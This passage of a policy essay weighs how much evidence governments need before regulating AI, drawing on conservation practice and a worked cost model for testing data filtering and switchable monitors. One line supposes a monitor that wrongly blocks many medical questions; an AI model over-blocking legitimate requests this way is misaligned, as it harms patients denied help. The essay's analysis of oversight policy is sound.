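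Some evidence also suggests that companies aren't overwhelming regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. But a company can ask for delay without citing anything, and the paper did not examine lobbying or the research that companies fund.

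### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what AI developers can do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules can supply the missing knowledge.

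They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind. Among other things, governments could require developers to:

- register their most advanced models, including those they don't release
- have an outside body assess the risks and report its access, methods and findings
- monitor how people use the models after release, and report on this periodically
- report serious incidents promptly.

Governments could also protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. If every developer had to keep such records, none would gain an advantage by leaving dangers unrecorded.

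In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 goals as fully adopted in the European Union and one in the UK. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments. Several US states have since passed laws that make developers disclose their safety practices.

Such rules would do less to show which safeguards work, because none of the 15 goals explicitly includes a test with and without a particular safeguard. A government could require this test without telling developers which safeguard to use, so the requirement would still be a process rule.

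### Where the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues particularly criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They consider its proposed milestones, such as lists of risks and of possible policies, too vague to act on. They also point out that five of the authors had company ties that the article didn't list. (A later version lists several such ties.)

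A sensible reason for the high standard is that a detailed law written too early might impose pointless requirements and miss the most serious dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that the company first supported transparency laws because it was unclear what form the risks would take. Under these laws, developers would disclose their tests, safety procedures and serious incidents, and legislators could later use this evidence to write narrower laws.

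Supporters of evidence-based policy don't necessarily insist on waiting for harm. *The California Report* counts simulations, attacks staged by testers and historical comparisons as evidence, and notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It recommends disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are also among Casper and colleagues' goals. Bommasani accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and wants researchers to pursue them aggressively.

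The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They disagree more about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what developers can build or sell, and about how much to trust people who ask for more proof.

Gathering evidence first can also take too long. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer sufficient because AI was advancing so quickly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments write such rules, but its change of position illustrates the problem with gathering evidence without a set end point. Governments could avoid this by deciding in advance which test results would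 trigger which rules. People might agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about when it will arrive.

### When do conservationists act without more tests?

Some conservationists think they already know enough to act on their field's biggest problems. According to Mongabay, the ecologist Sandra Díaz told *Nature* that there is substantial evidence on some interventions, particularly those dealing with harmful subsidies and policy failures. In such cases the obstacle is a lack of political will.

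Conservationists may know why a species is declining without knowing the best remedy. Gonzalez-Suarez (2026), in *We have enough evidence to tackle the most prevalent threats*, describes a study that compared the threats to more than 35,000 species with the actions in the Conservation Evidence database. Farming and the direct use of wild species, such as hunting, each threaten more than 30% of the species, and researchers have tested more actions against these threats than against others. Gonzalez-Suarez concludes that the evidence is broadly good enough to support decisions about them. But researchers have tested some of the actions only once or twice, and have done few tests of ways to reduce the damage from mining.

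For some AI harms, too, the main problem is that developers don't use the methods they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and says the main needs are common standards, wider adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. Casper was a lead writer of both papers, but this one had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. If they are right, a government that asked for more tests before requiring these safeguards would gain little from the delay.

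For less certain cases, Staples recommends matching the rigour of a test to the consequences of being wrong. A sound study may delay a project briefly but save time overall if it stops people from using an ineffective method for years. This matters most for large projects and long-term investments.

*Accelerating learning and impact in conservation* (Reddy, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) turns similar advice into three stages. The table adds a possible equivalent for data filtering.

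| Stage | What a conservation team does | Possible equivalent for data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Reviews past work, consults people and runs quick pilots | Try several filters on small models |
| Validating | Measures whether the action causes the intended result | Compare larger matched models, with outsiders trying to restore the knowledge |
| Scaling | Checks that the action spreads as planned and still works in new places | Require filtering more widely and retest it on new models |

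Even at the validating stage, Reddy and colleagues don't always ask for a controlled comparison. They consider one important if the action is new or risky, or if the team wants to expand it. If the action has worked elsewhere, the risk is low and little money is at stake, the team can simply track results over time. A team that wants a controlled comparison should plan it early enough to collect data before the action starts.

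Most of the team work for The Nature Conservancy, a large conservation charity. They illustrate the stages with the charity's own projects but don't test whether the approach improves results. The approach may also be harder to follow in AI, because a developer can release a model to millions of people in a day, while conservationists can expand a project from one valley to the next. An AI safety technique may therefore reach the scaling stage before anyone has validated it.

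### When is a test worth the delay?

Suppose the official is considering two rules. One would require filtered training data, which for existing models means training them again. This would cost £100 million, and nobody could recover the money if filtering turned out not to work. The other would require a monitor that developers can switch off at any time, so a useless one would waste only £5 million. For both rules, assume that:

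- the safeguard has a 60% chance of working
- if it works, it prevents £3 million of harm a month for the next five years
- a test would take six months, cost £1 million and always give the right answer.

These figures are invented. The official can adopt a rule now, or test the safeguard first and adopt the rule only if it works. Testing first is better when

(1 − p) × L > p × m × D + T,

where *p* is the chance that the safeguard works, *L* is the money wasted if it doesn't, *m* is the length of the test in months, *D* is the harm a working safeguard prevents each month, and *T* is the cost of the test. The left side is the waste that the official can expect to avoid by testing. The right side is the harm to expect during the delay, plus the cost of the test.

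| Rule | Harm prevented per month | Expected waste avoided | Expected cost of testing first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | £3 million | £40 million | £11.8 million | Test first |
| Filtering | £12 million | £40 million | £44.2 million | Adopt now |
| Monitor | £3 million | £2 million | £11.8 million | Adopt now |
| Monitor | £0.2 million | £2 million | £1.7 million | Test first |

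If delay costs £3 million a month, the official should test filtering first but require the monitor immediately. Filtering should also be required immediately if delay costs more than about £10.8 million a month, while testing the monitor first makes sense only below about £280,000 a month. Another advantage of the monitor is that developers can test it while using it, for example by running it on a random sample of conversations and seeing what it catches.

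If waiting costs £3 million a month, a test of filtering is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 22 months. A typical Campbell Collaboration review takes longer than that.

An unreliable test may not justify even a six-month delay. Adopting the filtering rule now has an expected net benefit of £8 million (60% of £180 million, minus the £100 million cost). Testing first raises this to £36.2 million if the test is always right, and to £20.8 million if it is right 80% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to £5.3 million, so the official would do better to adopt the rule without testing.

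The more likely a safeguard is to work, the weaker the case for testing it first. If the filtering rule has a 90% chance of success, the official should adopt it at once, even at £3 million a month. As a rough starting point for such estimates, conservationists can use a meta-analysis of 186 studies, cited by Reddy and colleagues, in which two-thirds of conservation actions improved the state of biodiversity or slowed its decline. Nobody appears to have a comparable figure for AI safeguards.

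The cost of delay is the hardest number to estimate. An average of £3 million a month could represent a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a disaster costing £3 billion. Someone who put the chance at one in 250 would estimate the cost at £12 million a month and adopt the filtering rule now. Two officials who agree on everything about the filter could therefore make opposite choices, and further tests of the filter would not settle their disagreement. The calculation also assumes that the harm stops once the rule takes effect. If a developer releases a downloadable model during the six-month test, nobody can recall it, so the delay could do lasting damage.

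### Who has to prove what?

The official needs much less evidence to require a cheap safeguard than to declare an AI system safe. A 60% chance of working was enough to justify the monitor, but a 60% chance that a system won't cause a catastrophe is far too low to justify releasing it. Similarly, a perfect score on 20 attacks is a good reason to switch a monitor on, but it isn't enough evidence to declare the system safe.

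The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If a government must prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it, the developer can release it in the meantime, whereas a developer that must prove its model is safe has to wait. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), many proposals put the burden on developers because they know more about their models than regulators do. The proposals include safety cases and markets in which developers would have to buy compliance services from other firms. Lee and colleagues would expect a safety case to include good test results and evidence that the developer's controls and monitoring remain effective over time.

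Developers have sometimes added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, released models with extra protection because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This was a reasonable response to inconclusive results, but it did not show that the safeguards were sufficient.

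Regulators can also ask developers for too much evidence. No number of clean trials can rule out every failure, so if regulators demanded certainty, they would keep every model off the market, including useful ones. They need to decide how much risk is acceptable, and should ask for stronger evidence when a failure would be catastrophic or the developer couldn't withdraw the model.

A safeguard that does harm also needs more evidence. A monitor that wrongly blocks many medical questions could hurt patients, even if it costs little to run and developers can switch it off.

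Companies can benefit when people confuse the two burdens of proof. A developer might treat missing evidence as evidence in its favour, opposing a monitoring rule because nobody has proved that monitors prevent disasters, then calling its own model safe because nobody has proved it dangerous.
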